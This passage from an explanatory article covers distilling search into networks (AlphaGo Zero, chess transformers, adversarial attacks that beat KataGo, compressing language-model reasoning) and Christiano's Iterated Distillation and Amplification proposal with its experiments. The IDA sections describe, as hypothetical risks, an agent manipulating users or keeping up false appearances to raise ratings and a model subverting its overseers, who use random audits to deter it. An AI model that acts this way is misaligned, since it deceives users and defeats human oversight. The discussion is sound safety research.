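where *α* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The weight falls as the number of simulations grows, so a longer search relies more on the values it has found and less on the policy it started from. With 100 simulations and *c* = 1, *λ* is about 0.1. The visits in the example then mean that the search valued move 1 about 0.11 higher than move 2 and 0.15 higher than move 3.

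If the network learned this target exactly and the search values stayed the same, the next target would be about 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, and the one after that about 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The policy would approach always playing move 1, a fixed point where the search would no longer change the policy. Setting *q* equal to *π* in the formula shows that, at any fixed point, *Q*(*a*) must be the same for every move the policy still plays.

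A fixed point need not be perfect play. If the policy gives a good move almost no probability, the search may never try it, and training then won't make it more likely. AlphaGo Zero reduces this risk by adding random noise to the policy at the start of each search. The values used in the search also come partly from the network, so an error can survive if the network makes the same error in every position the search reaches.

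Visit shares from short searches are poor training targets for another reason. Ten simulations can only produce shares in multiples of 0.1, and a strong move found late in the search gets few visits. Grill and colleagues trained on the exact solution of the formula instead, and performance fell much less when there were few simulations.

### What is lost without search

Silver and colleagues also trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and rated it with and without search. On their scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time.

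| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, five seconds of search per move | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network plays almost as well as AlphaGo Fan did with search on 176 graphics processors. But it is 2,130 Elo points weaker than the same network with search, so it would almost never win a game against it. Training compressed a great deal of search into the network, and each improvement to the network also made search with it stronger.

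Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a fixed teacher's search a network can learn. They had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human chess games, with 50 milliseconds for each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the estimates. To choose a move, the trained network rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating.

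The largest student, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2,299 in a tournament among programs, compared with 2,711 for its teacher, Stockfish. That gap implies the student would score about 9% against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, while Stockfish solved 99.8%. Few of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the student had not simply memorised the answers.

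The same tournament included two programs that train in the same way as AlphaGo Zero:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

These programs were 440 to 693 points weaker without search. The value network does better than the policy network in both cases, but playing with it means evaluating the position after each legal move, which is already a search one move deep.

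The student's best-known result is a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs there was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and the student was bad at finishing games it had nearly won. When several moves looked certain to win, it chose among them with no memory of its earlier plan, and could end up with a draw or even a loss. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the player that earned these ratings used some search.

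A larger student might do better, but the gains are shrinking. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and then doubling the size added only 40. Depth matters too, since each layer can add a step to the calculation. Among small students with the same number of parameters, those with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 or 32 all solved about 80%.

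A network can sometimes match its teacher. In Anthony, Tian and Barber's work on Hex, a network playing without search won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate. That search was much weaker than Stockfish, however, and Hex on a small board is simpler than chess. Removing search also does not always save computation. Ruoss and colleagues describe their models as too slow for computer chess tournaments, because engines like Stockfish use tiny networks that evaluate positions very quickly.

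### Strong programs with simple weaknesses

A program with a high rating against ordinary opponents may still have weaknesses that those opponents never find. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which is trained much as AlphaGo Zero was. They built an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo. When the adversary's search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's own network to predict the move.

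The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After training on 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo ran just eight simulations per move, although a slower version that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88%.

The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass early and trained a second adversary, which used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a large part of the board.

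| KataGo's search per move | Second adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 95.7% |
| 10 million simulations | 72% |

KataGo is already stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations, but the adversary loses to amateurs. Human experts learned the ring trick from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several top programs.

Search made both attacks less effective, but the second could still succeed. The search depends on the network's evaluations, so if the network considers the ring safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that capture it. A policy distilled from the search learns the same blind spot and has no search to help correct it.

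Search can also protect an agent from exploitation in ways that ordinary matches don't show. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each played an opponent trained to exploit it, and the paper attributes the difference to search. Each agent had only one such opponent, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, comparing agents only on average strength could miss part of what distillation loses.

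### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions that contained such rings. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these versions. They also built their own defence by having KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds.

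| Defence | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Offers KataGo a bad trade of stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
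| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The defended program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, but small changes to the shape of the ring defeated it again. People find these variants no harder to handle than the original. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the program it beat.

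To test whether the design of KataGo's network caused its weakness to ring attacks, Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program based on a transformer. Ring attacks beat the new program too. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, in which the program plays only opponents with the same weakness. Neither side exploits it, so the game results never correct it.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two types of network and cut the original ring adversary's average success from 70.4% to 23.9%. This result doesn't show that the problem is solved, because the adversary had not trained against the new design. Earlier defences reduced the same adversary's success even further, but new adversaries then beat them.

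### From long reasoning to direct answers

Language models can also give better answers by reasoning at length, sampling many answers and choosing one, or running a tree search over partial solutions. Developers want to keep the better answers without repeating this extra computation each time.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, an early method that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Yuan and collaborators in 2023, has the model try each problem many times and trains it only on the attempts with correct answers. If a model solves a problem one time in five, ten attempts have an 89% chance of including a correct solution, and training on that solution makes the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt. Like search in Go, the method has a fixed point, since a problem stops changing the model once every attempt at it succeeds, and never changes the model if every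 attempt fails.

Tree search can fill the same role. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) distinguishes systems that use search only to improve the current answer from those that also train on what it finds. The second group uses expert iteration, but without game rules to determine the winner, the results depend on how reliably the system can check its solutions.

Both methods reduce the number of attempts but don't shorten each one. To shorten the reasoning, developers use what the textbook calls long-to-short distillation, which it traces to the Kimi Team's 2025 work. In *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025), skipping the thinking section cut two models' output on AIME 2025 problems by more than 70%. The difficulty is saving tokens without losing accuracy.

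*Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) achieved a smaller saving while improving the answers. A Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning, a teacher with 8 billion shortened it, and the student trained on the shortened version. The student then used 25.6% fewer tokens on average and was more likely to solve a problem at least once in four attempts. The paper suggests that the student wasted less effort reconsidering its own steps. Methods that shortened the reasoning without training also saved tokens, but often made the answers worse.

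A model can also be its own teacher. *Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) describes a method called CRISP, in which the teacher is the model with an instruction to be concise, and the student learns to write concisely without that instruction. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher scores each of the student's tokens twice, once when told to think briefly and once when told to think hard. Training favours tokens that score higher under the first instruction than the second, and the paper reports a negligible loss of performance.

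Removing the reasoning altogether is much harder. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate itself with its thinking mode on, then measured how long its answers were with thinking off.

| Qwen3-8B | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model, thinking on | 17,556 |
| Original model, thinking off | 3,719 |
| After self-distillation, thinking off | 16,518 to 18,560 |

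The distilled model's answers with thinking off were about as long as the original model's with thinking on. It had moved the long reasoning into the visible answer, so any gain in accuracy with thinking off took nearly as much computation as thinking.

This can also mislead researchers who compare reasoning with direct answers. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) describes a model that was asked for only the final answer but wrote more than 16 tokens on 76% of the questions in two mathematics benchmarks. The researchers checked 80 of the long answers, and all of them contained reasoning. They also compared how much 29 models gained from reasoning on one of the benchmarks, MATH-500. When the baseline limited answers to 16 tokens instead of just asking for the final answer, 84 of the 406 pairs of models switched order. Testing whether a model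 has learned to answer directly therefore requires a strict limit on the length of its answers.

Compression seems to work better when the reasoning leads to the same lesson each time. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) drew written rules from a model's experience on 50 training episodes and added them to the prompt of GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. The weights did not change, so this is distillation into instructions rather than a policy. On four benchmarks, the rules recovered between 55% and more than 100% of the gain from reasoning, with 2.9 to 4.5 times fewer output tokens.

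The largest gains came in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Without the rules, the model often left out a necessary step. In one task that called for a cooled tomato, it put the tomato in the microwave without cooling it, then looked around twenty times in a row. The rules reduced missed steps from 35.9% of the relevant tasks to 11.5%, and repetitive loops from 28.7% to 5.3%. A stored rule can prevent the same mistake in many tasks, but it can't replace a long calculation whose numbers are different every time. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation before producing the next token.

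Developers can also let the model choose whether to reason. *PaceReasoner* (2026) trains a model to make this choice first, and to give only the final answer if the question doesn't need reasoning.

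## Iterated Distillation and Amplification as a safety proposal

Many tasks lack a clear training signal like winning a game. Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a public transit system. Developers could train a model to imitate people's judgements of such designs, but those judgements may be poor. They could instead train it on how real transit systems turned out, but each new result takes about ten years. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses this example to introduce tasks "beyond human scale", which no one person can perform or judge well. Christiano designed IDA for such tasks.

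### Ability against safety

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) is the standard summary of the proposal. It begins with a trade-off between how capable a training method can make a system and how likely the system is to be misaligned. Cotra uses the example of a personal assistant. Narrow methods keep the assistant close to what people already do, while broad methods give it a goal and let it work out how to reach that goal.

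| Method | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copy what an expert does | None |
| Reinforcement learning | Frequent rewards for choices that seem reasonable | Occasional rewards for how satisfied people are with the eventual results |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour | Infer people's near-term aims | Infer their deep, long-term values |

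A broad method can discover strategies no person would have thought of. But nobody knows how to specify an objective that covers everything people care about, so the assistant would pursue an approximation. Even if the approximation were almost right, the best way to satisfy it could be disastrous. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually correlates with real benefit. An agent trained hard enough to raise it might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

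Narrow methods reduce this risk by confining the system to the range of known human behaviour, and they limit its ability for the same reason. They don't remove the risk completely. One reader of Cotra's account asked whether an assistant rewarded for reasonable choices might create situations that make its choices look good, like a villain who causes a public threat in order to be seen defeating it. A reply suggested rewarding each change in *V*, a person's rating of how good the current situation *s* is. Over a whole rollout, however, these rewards add up to

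$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\right]=V(s_T)-V(s_0)$$

so the assistant would again be maximising the rating of the final outcome, as in the broad version. The answer to this was that maximising people's ratings seems fine over short periods. How narrow a method is therefore depends partly on how far ahead it rewards the system for planning.

Cotra then asks how anyone could build a system much more capable than the best humans if people can only align systems that closely copy human behaviour. Christiano proposes keeping the training narrow but improving the demonstrator after every round.

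### How a round works

In a 2016 post on *capability amplification*, Christiano gives a small example of how a person can get more out of a model than it can do alone. The person has to find out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and the model's answer to that question is "I don't know." So the person asks it three easier questions:

1. How do you quantify solubility? The model answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
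2. How much salt dissolves in a litre of water? The model answers 360 grams.
3. How much sugar does? The model answers 2 kilograms.

The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. This is amplification, and distillation then trains a new model to give such answers directly. Cotra writes the whole procedure as a short program, in which H is the human and A is the current model:

```
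def IDA(H):
    A <- random initialization
    repeat:
        A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

`Amplify` and `Distill` are the two steps just described, and `Distill` uses only narrow methods. Cotra does not specify the details of either step and notes that both rely on capabilities nobody had at the time.

The first round puzzled some readers because a model with random parameters can't help H. One suggested starting with `Distill(H)` instead. Another replied that the program already does this in effect, since H can ignore useless assistants and do the task alone. Christiano and colleagues describe the start of training the same way. H is the same person throughout and only the assistants improve, contrary to a further suggestion that `Amplify(H, A)` should replace H after each round. That suggestion was based on Cotra's description of the combined system as taking over H's role as overseer.

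Cotra's personal assistant shows how the work moves from H to the model. She calls the successive models A[0], A[1] and so on.

| Stage | Who does the work | What the new model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Start | H does the whole job, including writing emails and scheduling meetings | A[0] learns to do these tasks as H would |
| Round 1 | One copy of A[0] schedules the client's team meetings, another chooses lunch and a third balances the budget. H combines the results. | A[1] learns to produce the combined result directly |
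| Round 2 | H divides a larger job among copies of A[1] and combines the results | A[2] learns to produce the result of the larger job directly |

A[0] can't do anything that H can't, but it works much faster, and H can use many copies at once. By round 2, each assistant can do a job that previously needed H and several copies of A[0]. For example, H might ask one copy of A[1] to plan a client's business trip without dividing it into meetings, meals and spending.

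Cotra assumes that A[0] is nearly as capable as H, which she acknowledges was beyond the imitation learning of the time. One reader called this assumption misleading and cited a discussion in which Christiano had said he would probably correct it. The scheme can start with a much weaker model. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, the model first learns to answer the simple questions that H can answer unaided. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and the model learns those answers next.

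The model learns from the final answers, so it doesn't have to reproduce the steps that led to them. It may learn to solve a problem as a whole instead of decomposing it as H does. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important, because solving the parts of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering them together.

### Improvement without a score

This loop closely resembles expert iteration, with a human directing the work in place of a tree search. The main difference is that expert iteration has an external objective, such as winning at Go, and IDA has none.

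In the transit example, H might ask the copies to compare the two designs' usefulness, cost and risks. Their answers could draw on smaller questions, such as which groups of passengers each design would serve badly and how much disruption its construction would cause. H must then decide how much each consideration matters, which no measurement can settle. H's standards for a good answer are implicit in the questions H asks and the way H combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn these value judgements as it learns to make competent decisions. Nobody would then have to write down a reward function and train a capable agent to maximise it.

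OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) distinguishes IDA from expert iteration by the training signal, the feedback on how well a model is doing. Expert iteration strengthens an existing signal, whereas IDA builds one from scratch. This assumes that a person can break a task into clear smaller parts and perform the smallest ones. In defending a computer network, for instance, a person could separately consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. At the lowest level, the person only has to tell whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

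Christiano sees an advantage in training without a score. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he argues that a major source of safety concerns is the difficulty of finding a reward function that faithfully reflects what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's training suggests an alternative, which is to repeat a step that improves the policy. If the step also preserves alignment, the result should be both capable and aligned. In the discussion below the post, however, he agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than IDA and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. If H consistently combines answers badly, IDA has no outside signal, such as a lost game, that would reveal the error.

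### Humans consulting HCH

Without a score, it is harder to tell what the training is approaching. One way is to count the people whose work each model imitates. Suppose H always consults two copies of the latest model and distillation is perfect. The first useful model imitates H alone. The second imitates H with two copies of the first, which amounts to three people, and the third imitates seven. A reader of Cotra's account used this reasoning to argue that the *n*th model in effect imitates a group of 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 humans.

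Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He defines it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post first published in 2016, by imagining a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody could build this, but Christiano considered it the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

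The process can produce an answer if each Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the others into simpler ones. Readers had asked how it could work, since nothing gets done if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged. To prove a conjecture, for example, the first Hugh might identify three lemmas that together imply it and ask a copy of himself to prove each one. The copy working on the first lemma might need three more. Eventually some copies can prove their lemmas outright, and they pass the proofs back up the tree.

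The definition may also have more than one solution. Suppose the machine always returns a message so persuasive that whoever reads it repeats it as their answer. The machine would then answer exactly as Hugh would, so it would satisfy the definition even though its answers were worthless. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined if the chain of questions never ends. He added that if there is a bad solution, someone has to rule it out.

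### Three conditions and an argument by induction

Cotra lists three conditions that seem necessary for IDA to succeed, though probably not sufficient:

- **Distillation preserves alignment.** It produces a fast model that behaves as its overseer would, without adding harmful aims or losing important parts of what the overseer values.
- **Amplification preserves alignment.** Someone can specify a way of combining many calls to an aligned model that reliably avoids introducing harmful aims.
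- **Delegation has no ceiling for some people.** At least some human experts could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given capable assistants and unlimited time and memory.

The two conditions about alignment support an argument by induction, the form of proof that establishes a starting case and then shows that each case leads to the next:

1. H is aligned, and A[0] is distilled from H, so A[0] is aligned.
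2. If A[*n*] is aligned, then H working with copies of A[*n*] is an aligned system, because amplification preserves alignment.
3. A[*n*+1] is distilled from that system, so it is aligned too, because distillation preserves alignment.

Every model in the series is then aligned, however capable it becomes. Nobody has to judge a vastly superior system unaided, because H and copies of the previous model together oversee each new model. The condition about delegation makes the models more capable each round, as long as distillation loses less ability than amplification gains. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, compares a round to two steps forward and one step back. The new model is stronger than the last one but much weaker than the team overseeing it.

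The argument depends on both conditions holding in every round, and neither is easy to satisfy. A group of aligned agents can still do the wrong thing. In the FAQ's example, someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents proposes raising the number of views to achieve this. A second group is given that target without knowing its purpose, and counts every view three times. Preserving alignment also depends on the amplification method. Christiano warns in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but he thinks letting a nearly aligned policy think for longer might.

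Rare failures can also become common over successive rounds. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand calls, H makes ten calls for each decision, and one harmful answer spoils the decision. Even if distillation adds no errors, the next model fails about 1% of the time, the one after that 9.5%, and the third 63%. The FAQ's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines agents that are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right far more often. With a simple majority vote and independent errors, three such agents would be right 89.6% of the time and eleven would be right 98.8%. Copies of one model may share errors, though, which would make voting less useful. A related goal, security amplification, is to reduce the number of inputs that make the group behave unpredictably.

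Each distillation could lose a little of what H values, and the loss might be serious after a hundred rounds. For this reason, the FAQ says that IDA, contrary to a common belief, uses imitation mainly to get each new model started. Most of the assurance of alignment comes from reinforcement learning, in which H and the assistants reward actions they approve of and question the model about its reasons. At random intervals they examine its reasoning thoroughly and penalise any sign of subversion severely. Like tax audits, these checks can deter subversion without covering every action. But they work only if the model's explanations are understandable and reflect its actual reasoning. The FAQ describes producing understandable explanations as a major open problem.

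IDA therefore has two versions, which need different safety arguments. The reader who counted the imitated humans considered IDA safe when the new model imitates the combined system, but unsafe when the combined system supplies a reward for the new model to maximise. That reader asked for separate names for the two designs.

According to the FAQ, the property that has to survive each round is closer to what Christiano calls corrigibility, which it describes as alignment together with extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A corrigible model asks its overseers when it is unsure what they would approve of. Plain alignment might not last, just as an instruction passed down through a hundred well-meaning assistants could be badly distorted. Christiano's intuition is that corrigibility is simple enough for people to teach, and that a somewhat corrigible agent would try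 to become more so. Small errors would then tend to shrink over the rounds. He accepts that this may be wrong, in which case he would be much more pessimistic about the plan.

The condition about delegation concerns people more than machines. Christiano and colleagues support it by pointing out that organisations often achieve far more than individuals, and that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies have no office politics or conflicting interests, and they can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel. Even very inefficient collaboration can be enough, because if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something to learn.

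Some problems may be impossible to divide into pieces that a person can handle. In the post on *capability amplification*, Christiano imagines a team writing a very good textbook on general relativity. Each member works for one day and has never encountered calculus. One day may be too short for any of them to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who must still write sentences that explain it correctly. He calls this a hard problem. The same difficulty limits IDA, because a model that has learned only from H and earlier models can't be expected to solve a problem that unlimited copies of H could not.

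A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what a ten-level team could achieve if each person had a day and could ask the level below ten questions. Such a team would have about 1.1 billion members and do 3 million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if members could pass on references to material too long for one message. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

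### Why the result has to be cheap to run

Consulting a billion-person team would also take far too many resources, even if its members were all copies of a model. Distillation avoids this problem. If H consults ten copies, each training answer takes H's time and ten calls to the current model, no matter how many rounds came before. The finished model answers in a single call.

Christiano wants an aligned model to be competitive, meaning about as capable and cheap as anything developers could build without regard for safety. If aligned systems were much slower or weaker, companies and governments would be under pressure to use unaligned ones. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* illustrates this with two countries in an AI arms race. Both know the dangers, but neither will accept a less powerful system than its rival's. If IDA gave them equally powerful systems that stayed under human control, those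 systems could help them negotiate a treaty. Even if they went to war, people would still control the winner's AI.

Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect IDA to be competitive once the model is in use, because the finished agent is an ordinary learned model with an unusual training history. She leaves open how much training would cost. In 2017 Christiano gave an example of extra costs he would be happy with. The extra training for safety might add 10%. If training used one call to the amplified overseer for every 10,000 calls to the model, and each overseer call cost 1,000 times as much as a model call, that would add another 10%. His longer-term aim was for the extra cost to shrink toward zero as a share of the total as systems grew more powerful.

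The finished model also has to be as capable as its rivals, which partly brings back the trade-off between ability and safety. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano considers practical versions of HCH based on different learning algorithms. His intuition was that a version using reinforcement learning to maximise a human's evaluation could probably match the ability of the underlying algorithm, but a version that only predicts what the human would say probably could not. However, the reinforcement learning version is the one that Cotra's reader considered unsafe.

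Opinions differed widely on whether IDA could be both safe and competitive. One comment below *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* quotes Christiano's 2017 estimate that there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually produce benign agents at the state of the art in one major kind of reinforcement learning. The commenter was more doubtful about a narrower form of IDA that distils only by supervised learning, which trains on example answers. The commenter gave OpenAI a 5% chance of being able to build a general-purpose aligned agent this way in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, and a 60% chance in at most a hundred times as long. On those numbers, IDA would need government support to keep faster, less careful developers from building a general-purpose agent first.

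## Experiments and models that run the amplify-and-distil loop

Christiano and colleagues tested IDA in 2018 on five kinds of puzzle that ordinary programs can already solve, so they could check the model's answers, though they never gave it the correct ones during training. Later experiments used people or language models in the loop, but rarely both.

### Learning algorithms from their pieces

Each puzzle comes with a set of facts, such as the connections in a network, and the model A answers questions about them. Four processes run at the same time:

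1. H answers a sample of questions with A's help. H asks a subquestion, A answers it, and after a fixed number of subquestions H gives a final answer. The system records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with A's help.
4. A learns to predict the final answers from the third process directly, without asking subquestions.

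H′ is there to save H's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which takes far fewer examples than learning to solve whole problems. But it has to keep learning, because A's replies change as A improves.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Questions put to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* identical shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
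| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Ask for the values of the other two | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |
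| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

In the permutation task, *σ*(*x*) is the position to which one shuffle moves item *x*, and *σ<sup>k</sup>*(*x*) is its position after *k* shuffles. H uses two rules:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma\Big(\sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big)\Big)$$

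To find *σ*<sup>13</sup>(5), for example, H first asks A for *σ*<sup>6</sup>(5). If A answers 41, H asks for *σ*<sup>6</sup>(41). If A answers 17, H looks up *σ*(17) in the list of facts and finds, say, 30. A then trains to answer the original question with 30.

Questions about two or three shuffles need only look-ups, so A can learn those answers before it is useful as an assistant. It can then help with questions about 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15, and at the fifth stage 32 to 63. Splitting a question about 63 shuffles all the way down would take 63 look-ups every time, whereas the trained model answers at once.

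The look-ups always return the truth, so they give the training a source of correct information outside the model, as the rules of Go do for AlphaGo Zero. Errors can still build up, because each combined answer depends on several of A's answers. In the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues found that H′ and A together were slightly less accurate at each stage than A alone had been at the stage before.

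The losses were small enough for A to learn all five tasks. It needed at most modestly more training steps than an ordinary model trained on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. The ordinary model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while H handled between 6,000 and 24,000 questions per task. The experiment therefore met OpenAI's stated goal of matching ordinary training with less information.

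Christiano and colleagues tested both amplification and distillation over many rounds, but their H was a hand-written program. They say the results therefore don't show whether people can break down interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn to imitate the messy way people would do it. They also chose puzzles whose training questions already covered every subquestion H would ask. For a real task, someone would have to ensure that coverage. The program had no values for A to preserve or lose, so the experiment tested only ability.

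### Whether people can work in small pieces

Other researchers tested the amplification step with people. In Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay*, 103 programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require code. Each player had ten minutes to read the previous players' notes and code, make some progress and hand over to the next player. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

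Many attempts may have gone unfinished simply because they ran out of players. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. But more players did not always help. One problem passed through 41 people without being solved, probably because nobody could find a one-line bug in a ten-minute turn. A participant recalled spending whole turns reading ten pages of notes, and making the most progress when the previous player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

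The relay was a loose test of the idea because its players could see the whole problem. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran stricter tests in which each person saw only a piece of the problem. At first, people split up tasks and solved the parts, but Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that any interesting task produced an enormous tree of subtasks. Ought then switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers, reasoning that checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

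In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music review said while reading at most 650 characters of it. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was honest while the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who chose between the two experts' replies in the same way. The trees of questions still grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 195 assignments completed by 22 people, and never produced a verdict. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

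Ought (2020) then tried smaller trees with a fixed structure. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then built an argument for the claim. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw a single step, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. The experiment produced 2,722 judgements on 49 claims.

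| What the judges saw | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. The reported figures also overstate the accuracy, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' opinions after seeing the data. Two other reasonable rules lowered the accuracy of the largest trees to 59% and 55%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

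Some of the errors came from splitting up the evidence. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review, so no short quotation could convey it. Other errors came from steps that were still too complex for the judges.

These experiments tested amplification without distillation, using trees at most two levels deep. They were too small to show that people can't solve hard problems this way, but they give little support to the assumption that people can. In a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the researcher Wei Dai also called them not very conclusive. Ought ended them in late 2019 and, according to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, began building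 a forecasting tool called Elicit.

### Summarising books in parts

OpenAI brought people and language models together in a larger experiment. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words. Christiano was one of the project's managers. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the method worked upwards from short passages:

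1. A program cuts the book into passages.
2. People write summaries of some passages, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. People compare pairs of the model's summaries, and reinforcement learning trains the model to write the kind they prefer.
4. The program joins the summaries of neighbouring passages, and the model learns to summarise these in the same two ways.
5. The last step repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

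The amplification comes from the model's earlier summaries, which let a person write or judge a summary of a long section of the book in minutes. Wu and colleagues estimated that each training example would have cost over 50 times as much if people had read whole books.

They tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which it had seen. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%, so its best summaries scored as high as some human ones. On average, its summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

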